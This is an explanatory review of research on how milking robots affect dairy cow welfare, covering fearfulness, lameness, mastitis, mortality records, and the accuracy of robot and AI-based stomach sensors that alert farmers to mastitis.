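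The cows grew less afraid of people, even though people spent half as much time with them. A cow's fear depends heavily on what usually happens when a person turns up. Wildridge's explanation, in Farmers Weekly's *Cows milked by robots are calmer, research suggests*, is that cows might not much enjoy being milked. Once people had no part in milking, the cows associated them mainly with feed and fresh pasture. A person near the herd is now often just mending a fence, and a cow who sees this every day has little reason to move away.

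This account fits the time records, though nobody has tested it by changing one kind of contact at a time. The end of the twice-daily round-up probably affected the cows' fearfulness more than the extra handling, which might have been expected to increase it but added only 15 minutes a day, shared among hundreds of cows.

The study has no comparison farms, and the researcher and farmers knew whether the robots had arrived when they did the tests. Lame cows also run less, and the conference paper gives no lameness scores. *Transitioning from conventional to automatic milking* (Wildridge, Thomson and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, lists the robot maker DeLaval among its funders. Still, avoidance distance and behaviour at the gate both changed a lot, and in the same direction. At least on these farms, cows do not seem to have become wilder without daily handling.

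Calmer cows could still get less attention when they are ill. In a herd of 400, four hours of milking a day put the milker close to each cow's udder for an average of 36 seconds. An hour of moving fences near small groups doesn't guarantee each cow a close look. Calmness does help a farmer who decides to look, because a limp is easier to see in a cow who walks through a gate than in one who bolts.

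### The lost foot-bath

Parlour milking also gave farmers a convenient way to treat the whole herd. On the English farm, the cows used to walk through a foot-bath of 5% formalin five times a week as they left the parlour. Farmers use these baths to control digital dermatitis, a bacterial skin disease of the foot and a common cause of lameness. After the switch, the farm could no longer foot-bathe the herd regularly because one of the two robots had too little space at its exit.

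Nearly half the herd was moderately or severely lame both before and after the switch, compared with a national figure of about 28%. Jerram and colleagues had expected lameness to fall because the cows no longer had to stand waiting before milking or turn sharp corners on their way in and out of the parlour, both of which can damage their feet. The robot may have helped the cows' feet while the loss of the footbath cancelled the benefit.

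The evidence for this is only suggestive. The farm's foot trimmer recorded more digital dermatitis later that year, but linked it to winter housing. Lameness was worst in summer, when the cows walked further to pasture. Jerram and colleagues did not systematically record the cause of each cow's lameness, so they could not tell how much the missing baths mattered. Many cows had also been lame while the farm was still using the baths, so the baths alone had not been enough to prevent lameness.

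The farm stopped foot-bathing when the robots arrived because the bath had relied on the whole herd leaving the parlour by the same route at set times. A robot lets out one cow every few minutes, day and night, so a bath at its exit needs more room and somebody to keep it clean at all hours. Milking robots are not designed to record missed foot-baths, and the figures they did report looked good, with cows giving more milk and fewer cells in it. The farmer planned to bring back regular foot-bathing in 2019 and to manage the cow tracks better. A different barn layout might have prevented the gap in foot-bathing.

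### What else could explain the changes

Comparison herds, as in the Finnish study, can help to separate the effects of robots from those of new housing, and several years of follow-up can distinguish temporary problems after the switch from lasting ones. Neither method can separate the effects of more frequent milking, poorer teat cleaning and poorer disease detection, because all three begin when the robot is introduced. Researchers have to compare cows or farms that already use robots to separate those effects.

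More frequent milking is often expected to improve udder health. On the English farm, milking rose from twice a day to about three times. Each milking flushes bacteria out of the teat, but it also opens the teat canal and leaves the teat end less time to recover. Mollenhorst, Hidayat and colleagues, in *The relationship between milking interval and somatic cell count*, found only a marginal link between cell count and the length of the gap between robot milkings. Higher counts were more strongly linked to irregular gaps. A parlour milks every cow at regular intervals, so a robot could be worse for a cow's udder even if it milks her more often on average. But illness could also be causing the irregular milking, since a cow with a sore udder or foot may visit the robot less regularly.

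Some evidence also implicates teat cleaning. On farms with robots, Dohmen, Neijenhuis and Hogeveen (2010) found higher cell counts in cows with dirtier udders, which robots generally wash no more thoroughly than clean ones. The early peak in bacteria on the Spanish farms is also consistent with restless cows disrupting the cleaning during that period. However, dirty udders are probably bad for cows in parlours too, so the correlation does not show how much of any rise comes from the robot's washing.

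Changes in the herd can raise or lower the figures. *Performance perception of Canadian dairy producers*, which covers 97 herds that adopted robots, reports that the average herd grew by about 11 cows and that culling rose slightly. Culling a cow with chronic mastitis lowers the herd's average cell count without making any other cow healthier. Castro and colleagues found that only four of their 13 farms culled cows around the switch, seven cows in all. But some of the farmers also stopped milking cows near the end of their lactation, to lighten the work while the herd adjusted. That took those cows' milk out of the tank and let the farmers treat persistent mastitis, so it may have made the robots' first year look better than it was.

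When the German farm switched to milking robots, it also changed the feed, and workers began cleaning the stalls with the cows still in the barn. The researchers scored more udders as clean in the first two weeks with the robots than in the third, so the change in routine may have affected hygiene.

A learning period is quite likely, since bacteria and cell counts in the Spanish series were both highest in the first year, but it is less clear whether the cows or the farmers were learning. In the experiments, most cows were walking into the robot by themselves within ten days, whereas farmers on 38 Spanish farms, cited by Castro and colleagues, put the average adaptation period at about 188 days. Perhaps farmers spend the rest of that time learning how often to clean the machine, which cows to fetch and which alerts to take seriously.

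Poorer detection is the most important explanation here and the hardest to test with these records. If a farmer misses a case of mastitis, the cow goes untreated and her milk may go into the tank and raise the cell count, but the farm's treatment records will show one fewer case. A farm that became worse at finding mastitis could therefore appear to have less of it. Dohmen and colleagues found that farms that changed their milk filters more often recorded more clinical mastitis. Filters catch clots, so these farmers may have been finding more of their cases, although farmers with a lot of mastitis may also change their filters more often.

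There is some evidence that closer attention helps. Castro and colleagues cite Danish work by Rasmussen and colleagues in which a self-monitoring programme for farms with robots helped farmers find cows with abnormal milk when robot milking began, and then work through the alert lists efficiently. The programme also significantly reduced tank cell counts. This suggests that at least part of the rise on some farms came from cases that people could have caught earlier, however accurate the alerts were. To measure how many cases farmers miss, an outsider would have to examine every cow regularly, before and after the switch, and compare the results with the farm's records. The German vets sampled nearly the whole milking herd, but they left out the treated cows and did not report which infections the farmer had noticed.

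## Welfare surveys across farms with and without robots

A farm's own records leave out problems that nobody noticed. To avoid this gap, researchers can visit many farms, examine the cows themselves, and compare farms with and without robots. These surveys have mostly found similar health on both kinds of farm, and some have found calmer cows where there is more automation. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the robots, because farmers choose their milking system and often change many other things at the same time.

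### The German survey of automation

Lavrijsen-Kromwijk, Demba and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany*, compared 32 farms that one assessor visited between October 2023 and April 2024. All the farms kept Holstein cows indoors, in barns with cubicles where loose cows can lie down. The researchers gave each farm up to two points for automation in each of four areas:

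| Area | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking | Parlour | Robots, with people bringing the herd at fixed times | Robots, with cows coming by themselves |
| Feeding | Done by people | Done by people, plus a machine that pushes feed back within reach | Automatic feeding |
| Dung removal | Slatted floor, or a tractor | None | Automatic scraper or manure robot |
| Bedding | By hand or with a dispenser | None | Bedding robot |

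They called the ten farms with 0 to 2 points "not automated", the ten with 3 to 5 "semi-automated" and the twelve with 6 to 8 "highly automated". Farms in the same group can be quite different. A farm with a milking robot and no other automation would score 2 and count as not automated, and so would a farm with a parlour and a manure scraper.

The assessor scored welfare with the Welfare Quality protocol, a standard on-farm assessment whose 27 measures for dairy cows are based largely on the animals themselves. The assessor spent a day or two on each farm, timing cows as they lay down, noting dirt, wounds, limps and coughs, and counting head butts. The assessor also walked up to cows to measure their avoidance distance and rated the herd's body language on 20 descriptive terms. Cell counts, deaths and difficult calvings came from the farm's records. Software then combined the measures into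 criteria and the criteria into four main scores out of 100, and used those scores to assign one of four grades, from "excellent" down to "not classified".

The grades hardly varied. Twenty-nine farms came out as "enhanced", the second-highest grade, and three as "acceptable". Of those three, two were not automated and one was highly automated. No farm could have earned "excellent", because the researchers had picked only farms without pasture, and access to pasture counts towards the behaviour score. The average scores varied more:

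| Average score out of 100 | Not automated | Semi-automated | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 85.7 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Housing | 74.4 | 74.1 | 85.9 |
| Health | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Behaviour | 29.3 | 31.6 | 38.5 |
| *Part of behaviour:* human-animal relationship | 56.9 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| *Part of behaviour:* positive emotional state | 48.9 | 51.1 | 69.4 |

Of these differences, only those in behaviour and its two parts were statistically significant. The more automated farms also had fewer cows with dirty lower legs (p = 0.049), and the highly automated ones had no severely lame cows (p = 0.03). Those two results are weak evidence, since the researchers tested more than 20 measures and about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. The behaviour result (p < 0.001) is much harder to attribute to chance.

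Still, the better behaviour may have little to do with how the farms milked. Farms with milking robots averaged 35.4 for behaviour and farms with parlours 29.6, but the survey's highest and lowest scores both came from farms with milking robots. The gap was wider between farms with and without bedding robots (39.7 against 31.6). A bedding robot, which spreads straw, is unlikely to make cows less afraid of people. More likely, farms that own one also have newer barns, more money or keener managers, and the same could be true of farms with milking robots. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues tried adjusting for other variables and dropped them when they made no significant difference. But with ten or twelve farms in a group, no adjustment could reliably separate the effect of a robot from the effect of the barn.

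The researchers credit better bedding and frequent scraping for the sounder feet on the highly automated farms, which scraped their alleys at least hourly. That is plausible, but when they compared farms only by how dung was removed, severe lameness was no less common on those with automatic scrapers.

Having one assessor kept the scoring consistent, but that person could see which farms had robots. This matters most for the positive emotional state score, which differed most between the groups and depends on how relaxed or tense the cows look to the assessor. Measures such as cell counts depend less on the assessor's expectations, and they showed no clear difference between milking systems. On robot farms, 14.4% of cows had at least 400,000 cells per millilitre of milk, compared with 13.2% on parlour farms. *What have we learned about milk quality and udder health* summarises data from more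 than 3,000 farms in Ontario. Tank cell counts there were also similar with and without robots, though milk from robot farms had slightly more bacteria.

The German health scores leave out cows too ill or injured to stand, known as downer cows, because the farms had no valid records of them. In a parlour herd, somebody should notice such a cow when the others go in for milking. The survey therefore cannot show whether robot farms find downer cows as quickly as parlour farms do.

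### The people who work with the cows

Some of the differences in cows' behaviour may come from the people on the farm. *Human and farm influences on dairy cows´ responsiveness towards humans* (Ebinghaus, Ivemeyer and Knierim, 2018) reports a study of 32 farms in central and northern Germany over two winters. Nine had robots, and 24 were organic. The researchers gave 97 people who worked with the cows a questionnaire about handling them, then tested the cows while they were locked in at the feed barrier. One researcher walked up from the front to measure avoidance distance. Another stroked the cow along her back and side, released her, and rated how calmly she reacted.

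Cows were calmer in every test on farms where people enjoyed contact with them or thought friendly contact was important. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much people enjoyed voluntary contact, the typical avoidance distance was about 15 centimetres shorter, a large difference given that the average farm's distance was 19 centimetres. The typical distance was also about 12 centimetres shorter where staff could tell individual cows apart.

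Robot herds looked slightly more fearful than parlour herds in this survey. Their avoidance distance averaged 28 centimetres, compared with 18 in herringbone parlours and 6 in tandem parlours, but these differences were not significant. After adjusting for attitudes and other factors, Ebinghaus and colleagues found only one difference: cows from the four farms with tandem parlours had calmer body language than cows from robot farms. They also cite a French survey in which more cows let a person touch them on robot farms than on parlour farms. The two surveys gave conflicting results on which herds are tamer, and the people on a farm may well matter more than the milking system.

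A survey like this cannot show that good attitudes make cows calm, because people may simply enjoy working with calm cows. Other differences between farms can also mislead. Herds were calmer on farms where the staff changed more than once a year, but the turnover itself probably didn't calm them. Those farms were mostly organic communities with small herds and regular trainees, so each cow got more human contact.

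*Human interaction critical for Animal Welfare on robotic farms* is a press release from the robot maker DeLaval about its own study, from 2020 to 2022, of Agricola Ancali, a farm with 6,500 cows and 90 DeLaval robots. Using the Welfare Quality protocol, the company's researchers found welfare similar to that on a conventional farm. They were surprised by how much it mattered that staff knew how to move among the cows. They also found that the cows behaved differently depending on whether a waiting area served one, two or three robots.

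The finding that welfare was similar deserves little weight. DeLaval sells the robots, the press release gives no scores, and the comparison includes only one robot farm. The advice to train staff is more credible because it is a concession that the machines are not enough by themselves.

### Lameness in robot herds

Researchers have surveyed lameness in robot herds more than most other welfare problems, partly for a commercial reason. Robots depend on cows visiting voluntarily, and lameness undermines those visits, as Matson, King and colleagues (2022) point out in *Farm-level factors associated with lameness prevalence, productivity, and milk quality*. To measure lameness, a trained person usually watches each cow walk and scores her gait, though some farms now use cameras or other sensors.

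Westin, Vaughan and colleagues visited 36 robot farms in Canada and Michigan for *Cow- and farm-level risk factors for lameness on dairy farms*. On average, 15% of the cows they scored were lame, but farms ranged from 2.5% to 46%. In an earlier Danish survey, *Is lameness a welfare problem in dairy farms with automatic milking systems?* (2003), Klaas, Rousing and colleagues visited eight robot farms four times each in 2002 and found a similar average, with lameness in 14% of 1,322 examinations.

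Lameness appears less common in robot herds than in North American parlour herds in free-stall barns, where estimates run from 21% to 55%. The figures are hard to compare, though, because different teams scored the herds in different years, and not all of them count a slight limp as lameness. The German survey, for instance, found only about 7% of cows moderately or severely lame, compared with nearly half on Jerram's English farm. The range among Westin's robot farms is also far wider than the gap between the averages for robots and parlours, so whether a farm has a robot is a poor guide to how many of its cows are lame.

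Most of the risk factors for lameness are also known from other barns. Westin and colleagues linked lameness to the width of the stalls relative to the cows. According to Dairy Global's *Lameness management when using AMS*, a Canadian study of robot herds found that lameness was associated with thinness, age and cold weather. In the Danish herds, cows with overgrown claws had twice the odds of being lame, and cows with badly swollen hocks had nearly six times the odds, though the second figure is very uncertain. Thinness and swollen hocks may be results of lameness as well as causes.

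Lame cows in the Danish herds came to the robot less often. This could leave them short of food as well as overdue for milking, because the robot offered up to 9 kilograms of concentrated feed a day. Farmers usually fetched any cow that had gone 14 hours without milking. Klaas and colleagues suspect that lameness would have affected milking more if farmers had not done this.

### How many lame cows farmers notice

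Farmers with robots might miss more lame cows than other farmers, since they no longer watch the herd walk in and out of a parlour. The best evidence comes from 237 Canadian farms, mostly visited in 2011 and 2012. Trained assessors scored 40 cows on each farm for lameness and found 22% lame. The farmers estimated that 9% of the cows in their herds were lame that day.

| Type of farm | Farms | Assessors' figure divided by farmers' | Farmers who checked for lameness on more than one kind of occasion |
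|---|---|---|---|
| Tie stalls | 100 | 4.1 | 25% |
| Free stalls with a parlour | 112 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Free stalls with robots | 25 | 1.6 | 39% |

The farmers with robots did no worse at noticing lameness than those with parlours, and perhaps slightly better, though with only 25 robot farms the small difference between 1.6 and 1.8 may be due to chance. Nearly all the parlour farmers (94%) looked for lame cows as the herd came in for milking, while most robot farmers (85%) did so when walking round the barn. Robot farmers checked on fewer kinds of occasion but looked for more signs. Only 4% relied on a single sign, such as a limp, compared with 30% of parlour farmers.

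Farmers who milked in parlours had the chance to watch every cow walk past twice a day, but on average they counted only a little over half of the lame cows. In the survey, 98% of farmers said they routinely checked for lameness, and 99% thought it moderately or very painful. Many may have failed to recognise the milder cases, or counted only the cows they would treat. Across all the farms, farmers' estimates correlated only weakly with the assessors' (0.19), so asking farmers is a poor way to find the herds with the most lameness.

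The survey probably overstates somewhat the gap between the assessors' and farmers' figures for lameness. The assessors mostly scored cows in the first four months after calving, when the risk of lameness is higher, while the farmers estimated for the whole herd. The researchers dismissed this concern because the gap was no wider in large herds, where 40 cows are a smaller and more selective share of the herd. However, the tie-stall herds were the smallest and had by far the widest gap, which could have hidden a tendency for the gap to widen with herd size. The assessors also judged tethered cows by how they stood and shifted their weight, so the figure for tie stalls is not strictly comparable with the other two.

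DeVries (2019), in *Managing Robot Herds to Optimize Health and Welfare*, advises farmers not to let the robot's data replace time in the barn. The Canadian figures suggest that time in the barn is not enough unless the person there has learned to spot a lame cow.

### What a single visit can miss

The farms that take part in surveys are probably better than average. When Croyle, Bauman and colleagues surveyed Canadian farmers about lameness in 2015, only 11% responded. A farmer who knows the herd's welfare is poor is unlikely to invite a researcher to score it. If the worst robot farms and the worst parlour farms don't take part, a survey may find little difference between the systems even if one of them makes neglect more likely.

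Farms that bought robots may also have already differed from those that didn't. In *Housing, management characteristics, and factors associated with lameness, hock lesion, and hygiene*, a survey of 54 robot farms in the upper Midwest US, farmers most often named labour as their reason for choosing robots. If such farms had been short of staff, their cows may already have been getting less attention, which would make robots look worse than they are. Robot farms that were well funded and had new barns would bias the comparison in favour of robots.

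Surveys that visit each farm once can detect slow treatment across many farms. If farmers with robots took four weeks to treat a lame cow and farmers with parlours took two, about twice as many cows would be lame on any given day in the robot herds, other things being equal, and a large enough survey would detect the difference. A single visit is a poor test of one farm, though. If a cow goes down and dies after three days without help, a yearly visit has less than a 1% chance of falling within those three days.

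A severely lame cow may not affect the result even if she is in the herd when the assessors visit. In the Canadian survey, 40 cows made up only 38% of the average robot herd, so a random sample of 40 would probably miss any given cow. If the assessors scored her, she would add 2.5 percentage points to the farm's lameness figure, the same as a cow with a moderate limp.

Averages can hide a bad farm in the same way. In the German survey, the highly automated farms averaged 91.4 out of 100 on freedom from prolonged thirst, but one of them scored only 13.8. That farm was still rated at least "acceptable" overall, since no farm received the lowest grade.

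### Deaths and culling

Welfare surveys leave out cows who have already died or gone to slaughter, so records of deaths and culling are a useful check on the results. Few published figures break these records down by milking system. The broadest come from Lactanet (2021), a Canadian milk-recording organisation, and cover 5,776 mainly Holstein herds in 2020. Pipeline herds, in which people milk each cow in her own place, are mostly tie-stall herds.

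| Canada, 2020 | Pipeline | Parlour | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herds | 3,610 | 1,392 | 774 |
| Average number of cows | 66 | 168 | 120 |
| Cows that died | 5.1% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| Cows that left the herd for any reason | 37.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Left because of feet or legs | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Left because of mastitis or a high cell count | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Somatic cells per ml | 205,000 | 184,000 | 198,000 |

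Robot herds had a slightly lower death rate than parlour herds, partly because of where the herds are. Death rates are highest in western Canada whatever the milking system, and a third of the parlour herds are there, compared with 22% of the robot herds. If the parlour herds were spread across the country as the robot herds are, their death rate would be about 5.9%, very close to the 5.7% in robot herds. Robot herds had lower death rates than parlour herds in Ontario and Quebec, but higher rates in the West and the Atlantic provinces.

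Robot farms culled fewer cows for mastitis than parlour farms did, although their cell counts were higher. Their cows may have had fewer serious cases, or the farms may have missed more cases or been more willing to keep cows with chronic infections. The figures don't show which of these explains the difference.

Death rates in Estonia were just as close between robot and parlour farms. *Herd-level risk factors for cow and calf on-farm mortality* (Reimus, Alvåsen and colleagues, 2020) covers 212 herds in 2017 and 2018. The typical robot farm lost 5.48 cows per hundred a year, the typical parlour farm 5.41, and the typical farm with pipelines or jugs 3.71. The final model dropped milking system and linked deaths to factors including grazing, hoof trimming and who looked after the cows. Farms where only hired workers handled the cows had about twice the death rate of farms where no hired workers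 did, though large herds are also more likely to use hired labour.

The same study shows that raw comparisons can mislead. Tie-stall herds had fewer deaths than free-stall herds before adjustment (3.75 against 5.30 per hundred cows), but more after Reimus and colleagues allowed for herd size and other differences (5.41 against 3.90). The Canadian figures are not adjusted for such differences.

The result most favourable to robots also comes from Estonia. Rilanto, Reimus and colleagues (2020), in *Culling reasons and risk factors in Estonian dairy cows*, followed cows in 410 herds from 2013 to 2015 and counted both deaths and slaughter. After her first milk test of a lactation, a cow milked by a robot was 43% less likely to die or go to slaughter at any given time than a similar cow milked twice a day in another system. When the researchers instead classed cows by their milking system in the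 previous lactation, the reduction was only 17%. They adjusted for age, yield, herd size and other factors, but warn that robot farms also differ in housing, feeding and grouping of cows. Farmers who have just paid for robots may also be slower to cull because they want to keep the machines in full use.

Death and culling rates do not directly measure suffering. A farmer who promptly puts down a cow in severe pain raises the death rate, while one who keeps a lame cow for her milk holds the culling rate down. In *Welfare of dairy cows*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) looked for farm data that would reveal poor welfare, but could not derive useful links from the published research. They relied on expert judgement instead, and recommended that someone assess the animals in person when more than 8% of a farm's cows die in a year, including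 by emergency slaughter.

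## Field tests of the sensors that replace the milker's checks

Regulation 853/2004, the European law on hygiene for food from animals, requires producers to examine the milk with their own senses at every milking or to use an equivalent method, which can be a machine. Researchers usually judge equivalence by an annex of ISO 20966, the international standard for milking robots. The annex sets a minimum sensitivity of 80% and a specificity above 99%, according to *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010). A system that met this benchmark would flag at least four in five cows with clinical mastitis and fewer than one in a hundred cows without it.

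Hogeveen and colleagues noted that the figures were still under discussion, and *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches* (Ozella, Brotto Rebuli and colleagues, 2023) said the same 13 years later. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) gives the annex's minimum sensitivity as 70% and attributes the 80% to a later proposal by Hogeveen's group. All three papers give 99% for specificity.

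In the most useful field test of ordinary robots, Bausewein and colleagues found that the robots missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the cows with visibly abnormal milk, and that most of the cows the robots flagged had no visible mastitis. Cameras do not detect lameness very well; they do about as well as a vet who watches each cow for a few seconds. No sensor on the market measures cows' fear of people.

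### How a reading becomes an alert

Mastitis raises the milk's conductivity because salts leak in from the blood, which holds far more sodium and chloride than healthy milk. But conductivity also varies with the milk's temperature, fat content and the stage of the milking. Comparing the four quarters therefore works better than taking a single reading for the whole udder, since mastitis often affects only one quarter.

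A colour sensor shines light on the milk and measures the red, green and blue reflected. It can detect blood, but the milk's yellowness also varies with its fat, which depends on the cow's breed and feed. Hogeveen and colleagues judged that colour added only a little to conductivity. Cell counters help more. One type mixes the milk with a reagent that turns it to gel when there are many cells, and another stains the cells and counts them in an image. Ozella and colleagues describe a model in which adding cell counts to conductivity doubled or tripled the share of alerts that were correct. A sudden drop in yield or a rise in milk temperature can also count towards an alert.

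Each make's software then applies its own rule. GEA's main list shows cows whose highest and lowest quarters differ in conductivity by at least 30% over the last four milkings. Lemmer-Fullwood flags a quarter that differs by 35% from its ten-day average or passes a fixed limit. Lely combines changes in conductivity, yield and temperature with a cell count. DeLaval calculates an index from conductivity, blood in the milk and the time since the last milking, and advises farmers to check any cow who scores 1.4 or more. With any of these rules, a higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more sick cows.

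A rule's measured accuracy depends heavily on how long the researchers give each alert to prove correct. In the studies that Hogeveen and colleagues reviewed, this window ranged from a single milking to 17 days. One model reached 100% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity with a window of seven days on one research farm. Another, tested on nine commercial farms with a window of less than a day, caught only 40% of cases at 99% specificity. The shorter window is closer to what a farmer experiences, because a farmer who checks a flagged cow and finds normal milk will regard the alert as false, even if the cow falls ill the next week. Hogeveen and colleagues thought the window should be no longer than 48 hours, and none of the studies they reviewed met all their requirements.

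### Four makes on 114 Bavarian farms

Bausewein and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing robots on working farms and comparing each cow's alert status with her milk at about the same time. Between September 2019 and August 2020, technicians visited 114 farms once each and downloaded the robots' data. They then locked the cows in at the feed barrier, felt every udder and squirted milk from every quarter onto a plate. Of the 7,096 cows in the analysis, 239 (3.4%) had clinical mastitis, defined as visibly abnormal milk with or without other signs.

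None of the makers had a specific alert for clinical mastitis, only for udder problems in general, so the researchers agreed with each company which list to test. Most makes had a broad list and one or more shorter ones:

| Make and list | Cows with clinical mastitis | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval, index of 1.4 or more | 70 | 61.4% (49.0–72.8) | 89.3% |
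| GEA, difference between quarters | 54 | 75.9% (62.4–86.5) | 79.2% |
| Lely, all cows under watch | 78 | 78.2% (67.4–86.8) | 86.2% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood, conductivity alert | 37 | 67.6% (50.2–82.0) | 92.2% |
| *Shorter list:* DeLaval, index of 2.0 or more | 70 | 31.4% (20.9–43.6) | 97.2% |
| *Shorter list:* GEA, change within a quarter | 54 | 48.2% (34.3–62.2) | 93.5% |
| *Shorter list:* GEA, acute warnings | 54 | 38.9% (25.9–53.1) | 94.9% |
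| *Shorter list:* Lely, new in the last 24 hours | 78 | 28.2% (18.6–39.5) | 94.9% |

Bausewein and colleagues call the detection of clinical mastitis satisfactory because the confidence intervals for three of the four makes include 80%. This standard is lenient, because an interval that includes 80% shows only that the data don't rule out that figure, and intervals are wider in studies with fewer sick cows. A robot that detected 12 of 20 sick cows would meet this standard, with an interval from 36% to 81%. None of the four makes reached 80% in the cows examined, and their intervals overlap too much to rank them with any confidence.

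There are better reasons not to judge the robots' performance too harshly. The technicians examined every quarter of every cow, so they probably found cases that many farmers would have missed. Of the 239 cows, 212 had abnormal milk but no other signs, and missing one of these cases for a day or two harms the cow much less than missing a severe one. Only three cows were severely ill, too few to show how well the robots detect the cases that matter most for welfare.

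The study also excluded 37 cows that had gone more than 24 hours without milking, because the robot had no recent data on them. Some of these may have been lazy or low-ranking, but a cow with severe mastitis may be too ill to walk to the robot, and a milk sensor cannot detect mastitis in a cow that is not milked. Bausewein and colleagues warn that farmers who rely only on the list of cows overdue for milking may find such a cow too late, and they advise checking the herd in the barn several times a day.

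Many of the false alerts were probably partly correct. With all four makes, cows whose cell count had exceeded 100,000 at both of the last two monthly tests were more likely to get a false alert. Some of these cows would have had subclinical mastitis. In such cases the sensor may correctly detect inflammation in the udder, but the farmer who checks the cow finds normal milk and usually has nothing to treat.

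The researchers tested the standard equipment at factory settings, so farms with extra sensors might do better. Only seven of the DeLaval herds had a cell counter. But the researchers recruited farms from lists supplied by the makers, and only farms that maintained their robots regularly could take part. Smaller field studies cited by Bausewein and colleagues found similar or worse detection. In 12 herds in northern Germany, sensitivity was mostly below 60% and specificity above 90%. In ten herds in north-western Spain, sensitivity averaged 58% and specificity 94%, though that study used a chemical test for raised cell counts rather than visible changes in the milk.

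### How many alerts are right

A specificity of 86% sounds respectable, but it leaves the farmer with a list made up mostly of healthy cows. Farmers see only the alerts, so what matters to them is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cows that are in fact sick. It depends on prevalence as well as on the sensor:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

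Take 1,000 cows, of whom 34 have clinical mastitis, as in Bavaria. The Lely list had the highest sensitivity of the four makes, at 78.2%, so it would flag about 27 of the sick cows and miss 7. It would also flag 13.8% of the 966 others, which is 133 cows. Only 27 of the 160 alerts, or 17%, would be right. The table compares this with a system that just meets the ISO benchmark, first with the same number of sick cows and then with only one:

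| Per 1,000 cows | Lely list, 34 sick | ISO benchmark, 34 sick | ISO benchmark, 1 sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick cows flagged | 27 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Sick cows missed | 7 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Healthy cows flagged | 133 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 17% | 74% | 7% |

The benchmark system detects hardly any more sick cows than the Lely list, and nearly all of the improvement comes from its higher specificity. But when the disease is rare enough, most alerts are false even at 99% specificity.

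The realistic prevalence depends on which cases are counted. Bausewein's 3.4% includes every cow with abnormal milk on the day of the visit, however mild. Hogeveen and colleagues use a much lower figure, about four cases per 10,000 milkings, which is probably closer to the rate at which farmers find new cases. At that rate, a robot that milks 60 cows 2.7 times a day would encounter a new case about every 15 days, and a system with 99% specificity would raise about 25 false alerts in that time.

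Based on the Bavarian figures, a farmer with one Lely robot and 60 cows would have about ten cows on the list at a time, one or two of them with clinical mastitis. Ten cows is a manageable number to check, but the farmer may start to trust the list less if most of them have normal milk. Hogeveen and colleagues point out that a false alert makes more work with a robot than in a parlour, because somebody first has to find and fetch the cow.

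A shorter list saves work but misses more sick cows. On the DeLaval farms, raising the threshold from 1.4 to 2.0 would have cut the number of flagged cows from about 231 to 71 and raised the share of correct alerts from 19% to 31%. But the list would have included only 22 of the 70 sick cows instead of 43. Lely's shorter list shows only cows with a new alert in the last 24 hours, so it leaves out cows that have been ill for days. It works only if somebody checks it every day and remembers which cows were on it before.

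If the robot automatically discarded the milk of every cow on the Lely list, the farm would throw away milk from about one in seven of its healthy cows. This gives farmers a financial reason to set the threshold high, but a higher threshold will miss more sick cows. A farm could avoid this conflict by using one threshold for discarding milk and a lower one for checking cows.

### An AI-based sensor in the stomach

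Newer products monitor the cow's body instead of her milk for signs of mastitis. The Austrian company smaXtec sells a capsule that sits in the reticulum, one of the cow's stomach compartments, and measures her temperature, movement and cud-chewing. AI software compares the readings with the cow's normal pattern and alerts the farmer when they indicate possible mastitis. In *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) followed up 102 of these alerts on nine German farms in 2025. Farm staff examined each flagged cow, took milk samples and reported whether she developed clinical mastitis over the next four days.

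Forty of the 102 alerts (39.2%) were correct. The researchers had expected 80% when they planned the study. The observed rate is more than twice the 17% calculated for the Lely list, but the two are not directly comparable, because Pries and colleagues allowed four extra days for each alert to be confirmed. On the day of the examination, only 21 of the flagged cows (20.6%) had clinical mastitis. The study cannot show how many cases the system missed, because nobody regularly examined the cows without alerts.

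The share of alerts that were correct ranged from none of eight on one farm to all nine on another. Differences in how much mastitis each farm had, and in how carefully staff looked for it, may explain some of this variation, since staff made the diagnoses. Staff also reported the alerts and may have left some out. smaXtec provided the contacts for eight of the nine farms, so those farms may not be typical of its customers. The company keeps its algorithm secret, so Pries and colleagues could not work out why the false alerts occurred.

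Some alerts may have looked false because treatment prevented clinical mastitis. Of the 62 flagged cows that were never diagnosed with it, 32 got only an anti-inflammatory painkiller, seven got antibiotics (five with a painkiller too) and 23 got no treatment. If all seven cows on antibiotics would otherwise have developed clinical mastitis, the share of correct alerts would rise to 46%. If the same were true of all 39 treated cows, which is unlikely, the share would be 77%, still lower than the researchers expected.

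A painkiller for a feverish cow may be good care even if she doesn't have mastitis. Antibiotics are harder to justify because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria, and German guidelines allow them only in special cases for milking cows without clinical signs. Pries and colleagues conclude that farmers should never treat a cow based on an alert alone.

The stomach sensor may still be useful for severe mastitis, which usually causes fever. Eight of the 40 confirmed cases were severe, a larger share than in the earlier study that Pries and colleagues use for comparison. In five of the eight, the alert came before the farmer could diagnose the disease. The sensor also works when a cow stays away from the robot, so it could cover the cows that the Bavarian test had to leave out. Eight cases are too few to tell how reliably it would detect severe mastitis in those cows, and only one of the nine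 farms had a milking robot.

### How well milkers find mastitis

Robots should not have to be perfect to replace milkers, who also miss cases. Bausewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Hillerton that milkers find about 80% of the clinical cases that pass through a parlour. If that is right, the Lely and GEA lists nearly match milkers, and the other two makes do somewhat worse. But this is a single rough estimate, and a careful milker who strips every quarter will do much better than one in a hurry.

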